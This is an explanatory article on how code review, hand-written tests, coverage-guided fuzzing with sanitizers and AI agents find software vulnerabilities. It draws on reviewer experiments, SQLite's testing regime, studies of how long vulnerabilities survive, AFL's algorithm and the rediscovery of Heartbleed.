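# How fuzzers and AI agents find software flaws that expert code review missed

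## What are vulnerabilities, code review and fuzzing?

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker could use to do harm, such as leaking a password or running their own commands. Developers have long looked for vulnerabilities by reading one another's code, which is called code review, and by writing tests. Since the mid-2010s, many have also used fuzzing, which means feeding a program malformed input until it fails, and have run it day and night. Since 2024, language models that read code and run programs on their own have also been used to find vulnerabilities. Widely used programs on which other software depends have been through years of the older kinds of search, but the newer methods still find serious flaws in them, some more than a decade old.

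### An invented example

Suppose a small server offers an echo service. A client sends a short note, and the server returns the same note, so that the client knows the connection works. Each message carries the note and a number giving the note's length. In a language like C, the function that answers might look like this:

```c
void echo(struct message *msg) {
    int n = msg->length;              /* length of the note    */
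    char *reply = allocate(n);        /* room for n characters */
    copy(reply, msg->note, n);        /* copy n characters     */
    send_back(msg->sender, reply, n);
}
```

The programmer meant the server to make room for the note, copy it and return it, and it does so when the note is "hello" and the length is 5. But the sender supplies the length, and can write 5,000 next to a five-letter note. C does not check where the note ends, so the server copies 5,000 characters starting at the "h" and sends them all back. The last 4,995 are whatever was next to the message in the server's memory, possibly another user's password. The server often doesn't crash, and the request and reply look ordinary to its operator.

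The fix is a single line that drops the message if `n` is larger than the number of characters that arrived. MITRE's *CWE-130*, an entry in a public catalogue of common programming weaknesses, describes this mistake and gives Heartbleed as an example. Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, a library that many websites use to encrypt connections. NIST's *BF Specification of CVE-2014-0160 Heartbleed*, an analysis from the US standards institute, traces the flaw to the same cause. The code never checked the length in the message against an upper limit.

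A competent reader can easily miss the error in the invented function, because each line is correct on its own. C programmers learn to check first that the destination has room for the copy, and here it does, because the same `n` sets the size of both. The error is a missing line, and to notice it the reader has to ask where `n` comes from. It comes from a stranger over the network, but the code that shows this may be in a different file. The comment does not help either, since "length of the note" is true of every message the author had in mind.

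A test that states the correct length also misses the flaw. The tester sends "hello" with the length 5 and gets "hello" back, as expected. Longer and shorter messages pass too if their stated lengths are correct. Measuring coverage, the share of the code that the tests run, doesn't help either, because one such message runs every line of the function. Branch coverage is a stricter measure that requires each condition in the code to come out both ways at least once. But the author left out the condition this function needs, and it has no others, so the test scores 100 per cent on branch coverage as well.

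### The basic terms

The missing check is a vulnerability because it lets a stranger read what the server should keep private. NIST's *Vulnerabilities* (2022) defines a vulnerability as a weakness that damages confidentiality, integrity or availability when someone exploits it. If the server's only fault were returning notes in capital letters, it would have a bug but probably not a vulnerability.

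It is also a memory-safety error, meaning that the program reads or writes memory outside the area it was meant to use. CISA's *The Case for Memory Safe Roadmaps* (2023), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency and its partners, compares this to asking for item 11 from a list of ten. The echo function reads too far. If the author had instead given the reply a fixed space of 64 characters, the function would write past the end of that space when given a longer note. This would overwrite neighbouring data, which can crash the program or, in bad cases, give the attacker control of it. Such errors are common in C and C++, which leave most of the checking to the programmer. According to CISA, they made up about 70 per cent of the vulnerabilities that Microsoft disclosed between 2006 and 2018, although ITPro's *Want to build more secure software?* reported in 2025 that Microsoft's share had since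 fallen to 50 per cent.

A logic bug is a flaw in which the program breaks its own intended rules without crashing. For example, if the server stores notes and returns them on request, its programmer might check every length correctly but forget to check that the person requesting a note is the person who wrote it. The server would then give users other people's notes, even though every memory access is valid.

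The missing check is a zero-day until the server's developers learn of it. Anthropic, the AI company, uses the word this way, for any flaw previously unknown to the software's developers, and this is the sense that matters for questions of discovery. CERT/CC's *Improving Definitions of Common Terms* records that some people reserve the word for a vulnerability that becomes public before the vendor hears of it, and others for one that becomes public before a fix exists. A finder who reports a flaw usually gives the developers a fixed period to release a fix before publishing the details. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey by researchers at NIST and two universities, puts the common period at 90 days.

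Once disclosed, the flaw normally receives a CVE, a numbered entry in the public catalogue of disclosed vulnerabilities. (The CVE Program's *Terminology* calls "CVE" on its own ambiguous, since it can also mean the number, the catalogue or the programme that runs it.) Lbath and colleagues counted 39,638 new records in the catalogue from January to October 2025 and 89,749 in the same months of 2026. These figures cover only flaws that people have found and disclosed.

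### Four kinds of searcher

Searchers differ in what they look at, how they choose where to look, and what they use to detect that something has gone wrong, which testers call an oracle.

Human reviewers usually read a change before it enters the program. At Google, where engineers review almost every change, the author uploads it, and a colleague reads the added and removed lines, comments on them, and eventually marks the change "looks good to me". One such mark is enough by default. Because this process starts with a change, code that nobody is changing gets no fresh reading. Microsoft, in its *Reviewer Guidance*, asks reviewers to read every changed line and use a checklist of common errors for each programming language. A security auditor works similarly but on existing code, and tends to start where the program accepts data from strangers. In both cases, the oracle is the reader's understanding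 of what the code should do. This is the broadest oracle, since it can catch both the misdelivered note and the false length, but a reader who doesn't notice that a line is missing gets no signal. Google does not treat review as a complete check for errors, and values it more for keeping code understandable.

A hand-written test covers one input, or a small family of them. A person chooses the input and writes down the expected result, and the oracle is the comparison between that result and the program's output. This works well where somebody knows the right answer. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a literature review, gives the example of a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. For most real programs, though, nobody knows the answers in advance, and working them out by hand takes a lot of work. Testers choose inputs based on the program's description, its stated limits and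 past mistakes. CISA notes that development teams also aim to have negative tests, which check how a program handles bad input, for security-sensitive code. A negative test with a false length would have exposed the flaw in the echo server. However, only a person who has thought of a false length will write that test, and an author who had thought of it would probably have written the check.

A fuzzer runs a program on very many generated inputs and watches for failures. It passes these inputs to the part of the software under test through a small program called a harness, and it cannot test code that the harness does not reach. A coverage-guided fuzzer directs its search by keeping and mutating the inputs that make the program run new code. Its usual oracle is a crash or a hang. A fuzzer would probably soon send the echo server a false length, since it alters numbers without regard to what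 they mean, but the server may answer and keep running. Developers therefore add a sanitizer, instrumentation that turns a silent memory-safety error into a visible crash. With a sanitizer, the same input stops the server at the first character read beyond the note. *Fail-Aware and Explainable Test Oracle Prediction* (2026) points out that this kind of oracle needs no description of correct behaviour and suits long campaigns, but can miss errors of meaning.

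An agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools, reading code, running programs and acting on the results. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one at Anthropic that reads the source code, guesses at a possible vulnerability and runs the program to test the guess. Before the search, the model ranked each file from 1 to 5 to decide where to look, much as an auditor would, with the top rank for code that, for example, parses raw data from the internet. In the echo function, such an agent could trace where `n` comes from and then send a false length to see what happens. For memory-safety errors, it uses the same oracle as a fuzzer, a crash under a sanitizer, and the team concentrated on these errors partly because they are easy to confirm. For logic bugs, the agent has to rely on its own judgement of what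 the program should do, which somebody then has to check.

The misdelivered note is still hard for any automatic oracle to detect. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026), a survey of testing tools, found that only two of twelve systems that adapt to feedback had an oracle specific to security. The others watched for crashes and similar general signs, which a login bypass does not produce. In some fields, testers have found substitutes. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes one for databases, where any condition is true, false or unknown for each row of a table. A tester can run a separate query for each of the three cases, and the results together must contain every row in the table. If a row is missing, the database has a bug, even though nobody knew the correct answer to any of the three queries. No comparable check for who may read whose note works across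 programs, because the rule differs from one program to the next. A fuzzing campaign that ends without a crash is therefore very weak evidence that a program has no logic bugs, however long the campaign ran.

### What "heavily audited" means

No certificate exists for heavily audited code, so Lbath and colleagues defined it as code that experts and fuzzers had examined for years. In practice, several groups may check the same program. Its developers review changes as they come in. A sponsor may occasionally pay a security firm to read the code for some weeks (a paid audit), and some projects run a bug bounty, a standing offer of money to outsiders who report a valid vulnerability. Google's *OSS-Fuzz*, a free service, also continuously fuzzes many open-source projects. By May 2025 it had helped find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 other bugs across 1,000 projects.

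SQLite, a widely used database engine, has 590 times as much test code as program code. One of its test suites reaches 100 per cent branch coverage of the core, excluding some extensions. Its developers also run their own fuzzer, which checks about 500 million cases a day. They report that OSS-Fuzz no longer finds old bugs in SQLite, only occasional ones in new changes.

SQLite is also an early example of a stronger search method finding flaws that earlier testing had missed. For years the project relied mainly on tests with complete coverage. After the first practical coverage-guided fuzzer appeared in 2014, fuzzers for a time found many problems in SQLite. The developers' explanation is that coverage testing makes a program robust in normal use, while fuzzing makes it robust against attack. They say the two goals partly conflict, because a programmer who must test every branch has a reason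 to leave out defensive checks that should never be triggered.

Agents, too, are now finding flaws that earlier checks missed. Carlini and colleagues argue that almost all the trivial bugs are gone from code that has been audited so often, and that the remaining ones are hard to find nearly by definition. Their agent found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, a heavily fuzzed video library. Public records offer weaker evidence of the same trend. Lbath and colleagues found that, among flaws whose age is known, severe ones at least ten years old came to light between July and October 2026 at 6 to 11 times the monthly rate of the year before. Most of that increase matched the general rise in reports, and few records name the tool behind a finding, so the agents' share of the increase is uncertain.

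Before these discoveries, the same programs had produced a long series of clean results, meaning searches that found no flaw. The echo server could produce clean results too, despite its vulnerability. It passes its honest test, and it might pass a fuzzing campaign run without a sanitizer. What should we conclude about earlier clean results when a stronger searcher finds serious flaws in heavily audited code?

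## How much do expert review and hand-written tests catch?

People trust heavily audited code partly because many others have read it. In the late 1990s, the open-source developer Eric Raymond summed up this idea as "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow" and named it Linus's law after Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux. With many readers, no single one has to be especially good, because a flaw that one overlooks may be obvious to another with a different background. How many readers are enough depends on how likely each is to notice a given flaw, which researchers have measured in several experiments.

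### What reviewers notice

For *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues hired 30 reviewers to look for security flaws in the code of one web application with known vulnerabilities. The reviewers were fairly ineffective. The researchers warned that manual review could be expensive and impractical, because it took several reviewers to find a vulnerability.

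In a 2021 experiment, *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues asked 146 people, 105 of them with at least three years of professional experience, to review about 140 lines of Java that managed employees' holidays. The researchers hid the purpose of the study at first, because in ordinary code review nobody tells the reviewer that there is a vulnerability to find. Each participant's copy contained one of two vulnerabilities, both caused by using unchecked input. One version put text from the user straight into a database command, which allows SQL injection, a well-known attack in which the text changes what the command does. The other multiplied the number of extra holiday days an employee wanted to buy by a price, without checking that the number was positive, so an employee who asked for a negative number of days would be paid for them. This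 second flaw is similar to the one in the echo server, which also uses a number from outside without checking it.

Of the 80 reviewers given code with the SQL injection, 52 found it, but only 14 of the 66 given code with the unchecked number found that flaw. The researchers then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without naming the type, and invited those who had missed it to look again. Another 13 found the SQL injection and another 7 found the unchecked number. That means 45 of the 66 reviewers, about two thirds, still missed the unchecked number, a simple flaw in 145 lines of code. The researchers had also planted an ordinary bug to check that participants were paying attention, and in eight explanations for missing the unchecked number, reviewers said they had mistaken this bug for the vulnerability.

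Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, looked more closely at the effect of instructions. They gave 150 reviewers a 160-line change that handled registration on a website and contained two vulnerabilities. The code wrote the user's password to a log file in plain text when a database error occurred, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, an algorithm long known to be weak. Among 33 reviewers with no special instructions, one (3 per cent) noticed the logged password and seven (21 per cent) noticed MD5. In a group of 41 who knew the researchers were interested in security, 46 per cent noticed the logged password and 61 per cent noticed MD5.

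Two more groups received the same instruction plus a security checklist. One checklist had 22 items, and the other had seven, all relevant to the change. Neither checklist made a significant difference, so reviewing with a checklist, as Microsoft advises, may add little once reviewers know to look for security flaws.

Most reviewers probably don't think about security unless someone raises it. When Braz and Bacchelli (2022) asked roughly 180 developers what they focus on during code review, nine mentioned security. Once the subject was raised, 111 said they always consider it. Some developers also assume someone else will check for security problems. One participant in the password experiment, who had missed MD5, wrote, "I would assume there would be some separate security assessment."

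Long experience is not a reliable remedy either. In the holiday experiment, people who reviewed code more often were more likely to find the vulnerability, but years of professional experience had no significant effect. *API Blindspots* (2018), a study of mistakes that developers make when they call functions written by others, also found no significant effect of programming experience.

These detection rates allow a rough test of Linus's law. Suppose each reader independently has a 3 per cent chance of noticing the logged password. About 100 readers are then needed for a 95 per cent chance that at least one notices it. If each reader has a 46 per cent chance, five are enough. The 3 per cent figure is very uncertain because it comes from one person out of 33, but five people looking for security flaws could plausibly do as well as dozens reading for other reasons.

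The calculation probably overstates how much large groups of reviewers catch, because reviewers do not miss things independently. The most common reason that uninstructed reviewers gave for missing MD5 was a lack of knowledge or experience, and a second reviewer with the same training will often have the same gap. Braz and colleagues cite several studies of real projects that link more reviews and reviewers to better security, and one that contradicts them, on Chromium, the open-source base of Google's Chrome browser. Another study they cite found that only about 1 per cent of Chromium's review comments concerned possible security flaws.

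The experiments may understate what experts can do. The participants were volunteers reading unfamiliar code, and their reward was a five-dollar donation to charity. Two security engineers who tried the password code in advance found both vulnerabilities before reading the checklist. Specialists seem to do well on 160 lines, but SQLite has about 156,000 lines, and many programs are far larger.

### Different techniques find different flaws

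Large programs often have too much code to read in full, so security teams use other techniques. In *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?*, Elder, Zahan and colleagues (2022) compared four of them on OpenMRS, an open-source medical records system with almost four million lines of code. For the first, 62 students attacked the running system by hand, following their own ideas. For the second, the researchers wrote 131 test cases from a published security standard and carried them out by hand. The third used two automated tools that attack a running program without seeing its source code. The fourth used two static analysis tools, which scan the source code for suspicious patterns without running it.

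| Technique | Vulnerabilities found | Of these, more severe | Found by no other technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free attack by hand | 185 | 165 | 157 |
| Written test cases | 37 | 32 | 11 |
| Automated attack tools | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| Static analysis | 823 | 142 | 822 |

The four techniques together found 1,033 vulnerabilities, 1,003 of which were found by only one technique. Static analysis had one finding in common with the others, an error page that revealed system details. The two static analysis tools reported 598 and 235 vulnerabilities but had only ten in common.

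The totals can mislead because most of the static analysis findings were minor and many were near-copies of one another, such as 220 functions that all failed to specify which kinds of web request they accept. Part of the gap between techniques also arises because scanners report lines of code while attackers report behaviour. But the gaps remain among the serious flaws. The students found 119 of the 150 more severe injection flaws, in which a program treats a user's text as a command, while one of the static analysis tools found no injection flaws.

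The ranking also changes from one program to the next. Elder and colleagues repeated a 2011 study by Andrew Austin and Laurie Williams, who applied the same four techniques to two other medical records systems. One person spent 15 hours freely attacking one of these systems, Tolven, and found nothing. In the same system, written test cases found 36 vulnerabilities, an automated attack tool found 22 and static analysis found 50, according to the figures that Elder and colleagues reproduce. The 2011 team may have counted several alerts for one flaw separately, so the exact numbers are doubtful, but Tolven had plenty of flaws that the 15 hours of manual attack missed. *A comparison of the efficiency and effectiveness of vulnerability discovery techniques* (Austin, Holmgreen and Williams, 2013) extended the study to a third system and again found that no technique discovered every type of vulnerability.

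These medical systems had all been scrutinized far less than the most heavily audited code. A project that has used one technique for years will have few flaws left that the technique can find, so a new technique may add even more there. SQLite is an example of how far a project can take hand-written tests.

### Hand-written tests at their best

The 590 lines of test code for every line of SQLite come to about 92 million lines, split among four test systems that the developers maintain separately. The oldest has 51,445 distinct test cases, and the developers run a selection of about 300,000 tests from it before each change. Another provides the complete branch coverage. A third sends 7.2 million queries to SQLite and four competing databases and checks that all five give the same answer, so nobody has to work out the right answers. The fourth is the project's own fuzzer. Before each release,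 developers also go through a checklist of about 200 items by hand, because a person reading the output sometimes notices a problem in a test that passed.

Many of SQLite's tests simulate failures. To test what happens when a computer runs out of memory, the test system makes an operation's first request for memory fail and checks that SQLite handles the error. It then repeats the operation and makes the second request fail, and so on until the operation finishes without a failure. The developers test disk errors the same way, and they simulate power cuts in the middle of a write. They do not consider a reported bug fixed until they have added a test that would expose it.

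SQLite also meets a coverage standard called MC/DC, short for modified condition/decision coverage. It concerns decisions that combine several conditions, such as this line from the developers' own explanation:

```c
if( a>b && c!=25 ){ d++; }
```

The line adds one to `d` if `a` is greater than `b` and `c` is not 25. MC/DC requires each condition to come out both true and false, and requires the tests to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Three tests are enough here:

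| Test | a | b | c | a>b | c!=25 | Does d increase? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 7 | true | true | yes |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 7 | false | true | no |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 25 | true | false | no |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the first condition and have different outcomes, so the first condition affects the outcome. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for the second. Branch coverage would require the same three tests, and SQLite's developers say that branch coverage and MC/DC are nearly identical in C. They differ mainly when a program checks several yes-or-no settings at once. If the code checks whether either of two settings is on, tests that never switch on the second can reach full branch coverage, but MC/DC also requires a test that does.

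The three tests meet the standard but leave almost every combination of values untested. None of them sets `a` equal to `b`, so all three would pass even if the programmer should have written "greater than or equal to". None of them covers the case where `d` already holds the largest number it can store, so that adding one would overflow. If `a`, `b` and `c` are 32-bit whole numbers, there are about 8 × 10<sup>28</sup> possible combinations. At the 500 million cases a day that SQLite's fuzzer checks, trying them all would take more than 10<sup>17</sup> years. Any practical test suite can therefore cover only a few values, and its writers have to hope that the rest behave in the same way.

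SQLite's developers deal with part of this problem by marking values that need their own test. In the example, they would add one marker for `a` equal to `b` and another for `a` exactly one greater than `b`, and the coverage tool would check that the tests include both cases. SQLite contains 1,184 such markers. The developers also check the tests themselves with a script that alters the program's branches one at a time, so that a branch is always or never taken, and confirms that at least one test then fails. Both methods depend on what the developers have already thought of. Somebody has to see that a value is special before marking it, and the script can alter only branches that exist, so it would not reveal a missing check like the one in the echo server.

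Coverage-guided fuzzing was useful to SQLite partly because it tried inputs that nobody had imagined. Most of the problems found by the first such fuzzer were failed assertions, though it also found a fair number of crashes and a few wrong answers. An assertion is a line where the programmer states a condition that should always be true at that point, and the program stops if it is false. SQLite has 6,754 of them. The fuzzer had therefore found inputs for which the developers' stated beliefs about their own code were wrong, even after years of tests they had written based on the same beliefs.

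The developers now spend most of their testing time on fuzzing but have kept the older tests. When a fuzzer finds a problem, the full-coverage tests let them fix it quickly with little risk of breaking something else. They have also added the most interesting inputs from past fuzzing, a few thousand out of billions, to the routine tests. They mark each defensive check that should never be triggered so that the coverage measurement leaves it out, which lets them reach 100 per cent coverage without deleting safeguards.

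Static analysis produced the longest list of flaws in OpenMRS but has been little help with SQLite. SQLite's developers say they have introduced more bugs while trying to silence the tools' warnings than the tools have found. One would expect this of a program whose easy flaws are gone. Even so, Google's AI agent Big Sleep later found a vulnerability that SQLite's testing had missed.

### How long vulnerabilities stay in the code

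If review and testing caught most vulnerabilities early, the ones found later should be young. In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) measured the lifetime of vulnerabilities, which is the time between the change that introduced a flaw and the change that fixed it. They studied 11 open-source projects written mainly in C or C++, including Linux, Firefox and OpenSSL, and started with 5,914 CVEs for which they could identify the fix.

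A flaw's fix is usually easy to date, but its origin is not. The researchers estimated the origin by averaging the dates when developers had last changed the lines around the fix. They checked this method on 1,171 vulnerabilities whose origin was already known. An estimate for a single flaw could easily be wrong by two or three years, but the errors mostly cancelled out, and the overall average was only 117 days too high.

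The average lifetime was 1,501 days, or about four years, and the median was about three. Chromium had the shortest average, at two years. The average was three years for FFmpeg, nearly five for Linux, seven for OpenSSL and almost nine for Tcpdump, a tool for inspecting network traffic. Lifetimes closely follow the age of the code in general, since a young or frequently rewritten program cannot contain many old flaws. The averages therefore can't be used to rank how well each project reviews its code.

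The lifetimes roughly follow an exponential curve, as they would if every flaw had the same chance of being found each year, however long it had already been there. With an average lifetime of four years, about 9 per cent of flaws would last more than ten years, and a flaw that had already survived for five years would last another four on average. On this pattern, some flaws last a decade by luck, so a vulnerability's long survival does not show that it was unusually hard to find.

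The true lifetimes are probably longer, since the data include only flaws that somebody found and fixed. The average leaves out any vulnerability from 2005 that nobody had noticed by 2022, and the old flaws that were found in 2026. *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities* (Iannone, Guadagni and colleagues, 2023) reports a less striking figure from another large collection, that half of the vulnerabilities stayed unfixed for more than a year. It also found that developers mostly removed vulnerabilities by adding new code to check inputs, so the missing check in the echo server is a common kind of mistake.

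Alexopoulos and colleagues also found that the introduction of fuzzing had not significantly shortened the lifetimes of memory-related vulnerabilities. Fuzzing could still have helped, because fixing a ten-year-old flaw that a fuzzer uncovered makes the program safer but raises the average age of the flaws fixed that year.

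## How does coverage-guided fuzzing find what readers missed?

Coverage-guided fuzzing grew out of a much cruder method. In the late 1980s, a University of Wisconsin researcher was working from home over a dial-up line during a storm, and the rain added stray characters to what he typed. He was surprised that these characters kept crashing standard programs.

In *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) turned the accident into an experiment. They wrote a program called fuzz that produced streams of up to 100,000 random characters, and fed these to 88 Unix utilities, the everyday programs that come with the operating system, such as text editors, compilers and mail readers. They counted a utility as failing only if it crashed or hung, so one that printed nonsense passed.

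On the six versions of Unix that the researchers tested fully, between 24.5 and 33.3 per cent of the utilities failed. IBM had put its version, AIX, through commercial product testing, but 12 of the 49 utilities tested on it still failed, a share only slightly below the next lowest. The researchers concluded that random input finds errors that ordinary testing does not easily find.

Many of the crashes came from loops that wrote characters into an array without checking where it ended. One loop in the debugger adb read characters until the end of a line, so it ran forever if the file ended mid-line. The researchers guessed that the programmer had thought this unlikely or found it awkward to handle.

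An error in csh, a program that runs users' commands, was harder to see. When a user asked csh to repeat an earlier command that it could not find, csh put the user's text into an error message and passed it to a printing function. That function treats a per cent sign as the start of a formatting instruction, so some requests containing a per cent sign crashed csh. A reviewer reading only the error message or only the printing code would probably have found nothing wrong.

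Miller's group published its tool, its inputs and its suggested fixes. According to *Classic Fuzz Command Line*, a chapter from a Wisconsin course, the group returned to the tests in 1995 because programs did not seem to be getting more reliable.

Many programs first check that their input has the right form. Purely random input almost always fails this check, so the code behind it rarely runs. SQLite's developers write that fuzzing was not an effective way to find bugs until 2014. Miller's results contradict this as a general claim, but it may well be true of programs as thoroughly tested as SQLite.

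### How AFL uses feedback

The change that SQLite's developers date to 2014 was American fuzzy lop (AFL), a fuzzer by Michal Zalewski, who worked on Google's security team. AFL starts with a seed corpus, a small set of ordinary inputs such as a few valid image files. It also needs a copy of the program compiled with extra instructions at each branch to record the path of every run.

The record consists of jumps between blocks, where a block is a stretch of code that runs from start to finish without branching. Zalewski's *Technical “whitepaper” for afl-fuzz*, which the successor project AFL++ keeps online, explains why AFL records jumps and not just blocks. Suppose one run visits blocks A, B, C, D and E in that order, and another visits A, B, D, C and E. A list of the blocks visited would be the same for both, but only the second run jumps from B to D. Zalewski reasoned that vulnerabilities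 come more often from an unexpected jump between two pieces of code than from reaching a new piece.

AFL also records roughly how often each jump occurs, using ranges such as 1, 2, 3, 4–7 and 8–15. If a block that had always run once runs twice, AFL treats this as new behaviour. It ignores a loop going from 47 rounds to 48 because both counts fall in the same range.

AFL++'s *The afl-fuzz approach* sets out the algorithm in numbered steps, which come to roughly this:

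```
queue = the seed corpus
seen  = all jumps and counts from running the seeds

repeat until someone stops the fuzzer:
    parent = next input in queue
    repeat many times:
        child = a mutated copy of parent
        run the program on child and record its jumps
        if the program crashed or hung:
            save child for a person to examine
        else if child produced a jump or count not in seen:
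            add child to queue
            add its jumps and counts to seen
```

AFL also shortens each input as far as it can without changing the path the program takes, because short inputs run faster and a mutation is more likely to hit something important in them. The mutations are simple. AFL flips bits, adds and subtracts small numbers, and inserts values that often cause trouble, such as 0, 1 and the largest whole number the program can store. Later it makes several random changes at once and splices inputs together. It generally does not analyse what a change will do, and is guided almost entirely by which results it keeps. For most programs, the queue grows to between 1,000 and 10,000 inputs.

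Some arithmetic shows how much this helps. Suppose a program rejects any file that does not begin with the four letters FUZZ. A byte has 256 possible values, so four bytes have 256<sup>4</sup> combinations, or about 4.3 billion. If the program compares all four bytes at once, a fuzzer that fills them at random needs about 4.3 billion tries on average, because every wrong guess leads to the same rejection. Now suppose the program checks them one by one:

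```c
if (in[0] == 'F')
    if (in[1] == 'U')
        if (in[2] == 'Z')
            if (in[3] == 'Z')
                parse(in);
```

An input that begins with F takes a jump that no earlier input took, so the fuzzer keeps it and makes new inputs from it. The fuzzer then only has to find the U. Each letter takes 256 tries on average, so all four take an average of 4 × 256 = 1,024 tries.

This count includes only mutations of the right byte, but the fuzzer picks bytes at random. In a file of 1,000 bytes, a mutation hits the right one about once in 1,000 tries, so the total rises to about a million. At 1,000 runs a second, a million tries take 17 minutes, while the 4.3 billion tries of a blind search take 50 days. The gap widens quickly with length. For an eight-letter word, the search with feedback would take 34 minutes and the blind one more than 500 million years.

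Real programs often compare several bytes in one operation, so matching only some of them gives the fuzzer no new coverage. A valid seed file will already contain the right bytes, and testers can also supply a dictionary of keywords from the input format.

Zalewski measured the effect of feedback by fuzzing GNU patch, a program that applies a list of changes, called a diff, to a file. Each session started from a dummy text file that was not a diff, and the blind fuzzer ran for about as many rounds as the others.

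| Inputs that the fuzzer kept | Jumps reached | Best input it produced |
|---|---|---|
| None (blind fuzzing) | 265 | The first four bytes of a diff |
| Those that reached a new block | 1,130 | An almost valid diff |
| Those that took a new jump | 2,070 | A diff with one group of changes |
| Those with a new jump or a new count | 2,597 | A diff with four groups of changes |

With full feedback, AFL reached about ten times as many jumps as blind fuzzing and reconstructed much of the diff format without any description of it. In a second test, Zalewski started from a valid diff and allowed only the simplest mutations. The gap shrank, with AFL's full method reaching 2,040 jumps and blind fuzzing 1,409. Only AFL's full method caused a crash, and it caused just one, so the test is much better evidence about reaching code than about finding flaws.

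### Making silent errors visible

A fuzzer can reach faulty code and still miss the flaw if the program keeps running normally. Address Sanitizer, a feature of the two most common free C compilers, is the sanitizer that fuzzers most often use to detect memory-safety errors. It marks off limits the memory around each area the program has reserved, and adds a check to the program's memory accesses. If the program touches the forbidden memory, it stops and prints the line of code responsible.

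Programmers already had a tool for catching such errors, called Valgrind, but it makes a program run about 20 times slower. Address Sanitizer slows a program by a factor of only about 1.8, according to its developers. The difference matters more for fuzzing than for debugging a single run, because a fuzzer needs millions of runs. With Address Sanitizer, it can do about 11 times as many in the same time on the same computer.

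A sanitizer can also detect other kinds of error, if someone can state a rule that the program should never break. Google's *Fuzzing beyond memory corruption* (2022) describes one called SystemSan, which detects when text from an input runs as a command. It soon exposed a serious vulnerability in TinyGLTF, a library that reads files containing 3D models. The library passed file names from the model to a system function that expands abbreviations in file paths but also runs any commands in them. Opening a malicious model could therefore run an attacker's commands without any memory-safety error, so Address Sanitizer would not have detected the flaw.

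Unlike the echo server's rule about who may read whose note, the rule behind SystemSan applies to almost any program, because a file of shapes or pictures should never be able to make a program run commands.

### Heartbleed

Heartbleed was the same flaw as the echo server's, but in OpenSSL, which protected much of the web. TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections, has an optional echo service called the heartbeat. OpenSSL's code for answering a heartbeat used the length the sender stated without checking it.

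Neither the programmer who wrote the heartbeat code nor the OpenSSL developer who reviewed it noticed the missing check. OpenSSL released the code in version 1.0.1 in March 2012, and the flaw became public about two years later, on 7 April 2014. That is short for OpenSSL, whose vulnerabilities lasted seven years on average in the study of lifetimes by Alexopoulos and colleagues. Still, many people asked how such a simple mistake could have stayed hidden in such important software. David Wheeler, a software security specialist, points out in *How to Prevent the next Heartbleed* that many widely used tools and techniques for finding this kind of defect had not found it.

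Neel Mehta of Google and the security company Codenomicon then found it independently. Mehta was first, reportedly while auditing OpenSSL's source code by hand, so an expert reader did eventually notice the missing check. Codenomicon was testing an extension to a fuzzer it had built specifically for the protocol. ForAllSecure's *Hunting The Next Heartbleed*, a podcast from a company that sells fuzzing tools, says Codenomicon's researchers noticed consistently odd replies. The server never crashed, but it returned more data than the protocol allowed, so Codenomicon's oracle depended on knowing what a correct reply looked like.

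A year after the disclosure, the journalist Hanno Böck tested whether a fuzzer with no such knowledge would have found the flaw. He ran AFL with Address Sanitizer on OpenSSL 1.0.1f, the last vulnerable version (Böck, 2015, *How Heartbleed could've been found*). AFL could only supply files at the time, and the heartbeat code handles network messages, so Böck wrote a harness in which two copies of OpenSSL exchange messages inside one program. The harness saved these messages as files and could replace any of them with a file from AFL. His only seed was the client's opening message to the server in an ordinary connection.

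The first crash came after about six hours. The sanitizer's report showed that the function that processes heartbeats had tried to copy 32,768 bytes from a 17,736-byte area of memory.

AFL's seed was a greeting, so AFL had to turn it into a heartbeat. Each TLS message begins with a number for its type, and the numbers for a greeting and a heartbeat differ by only two. AFL routinely adds small numbers to bytes. The altered message would have entered the heartbeat code for the first time, so AFL would have kept it and mutated it further. Flipping a single bit changes a length of zero to 32,768. AFL may therefore have needed only two small changes to get from the greeting to Heartbleed, although Böck did not trace the steps.

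Böck tried to avoid using specific knowledge of the flaw, and put none into the seed, but hindsight still helped. He knew that the network code of this version was worth attacking, and the test needed a harness that reached it. OpenSSL manages part of its own memory, and Böck at first switched this off in case it hid the error from the sanitizer, but AFL also found Heartbleed with the normal settings. Kostya Serebryany, a Google engineer, repeated the result faster with a different fuzzer. Wheeler (2015), who had earlier only speculated that this combination of tools could find Heartbleed, called the confirmation really important.

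Böck thought AFL probably could not have found Heartbleed easily before the flaw was disclosed in 2014. AFL already existed, but hardly anyone had heard of it. Early versions needed extra work to support 64-bit programs, and Böck remembered failing to make one run with Address Sanitizer. By 2015, AFL could find the flaw with one home-made harness and a few hours of computing. Böck also ran the same harness on the newest OpenSSL code and found nothing, but noted that other protocol versions and extensions remained to be tried.

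### Zalewski's test of SQLite

A week after Böck's post, Zalewski (2015) published *Finding bugs in SQLite, the easy way*, which reports the results of using AFL on a program with a much stronger record of testing. He called SQLite exceptionally well tested and robust. It was still worth attacking because some web browsers let websites send it queries, so a flaw in how it reads them could give a malicious site a way into the browser.

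Databases are awkward to fuzz because they take their instructions in SQL, a language with strict grammar. A random change to a valid query nearly always breaks it, and the database rejects it at once. Testers had usually dealt with this by writing a detailed model of the grammar. Zalewski instead gave AFL a list of SQL's reserved words and some sample queries, and relied on coverage feedback. When a mutation happens to put a word where the grammar allows it, SQLite runs code it would otherwise have skipped, and AFL keeps the query.

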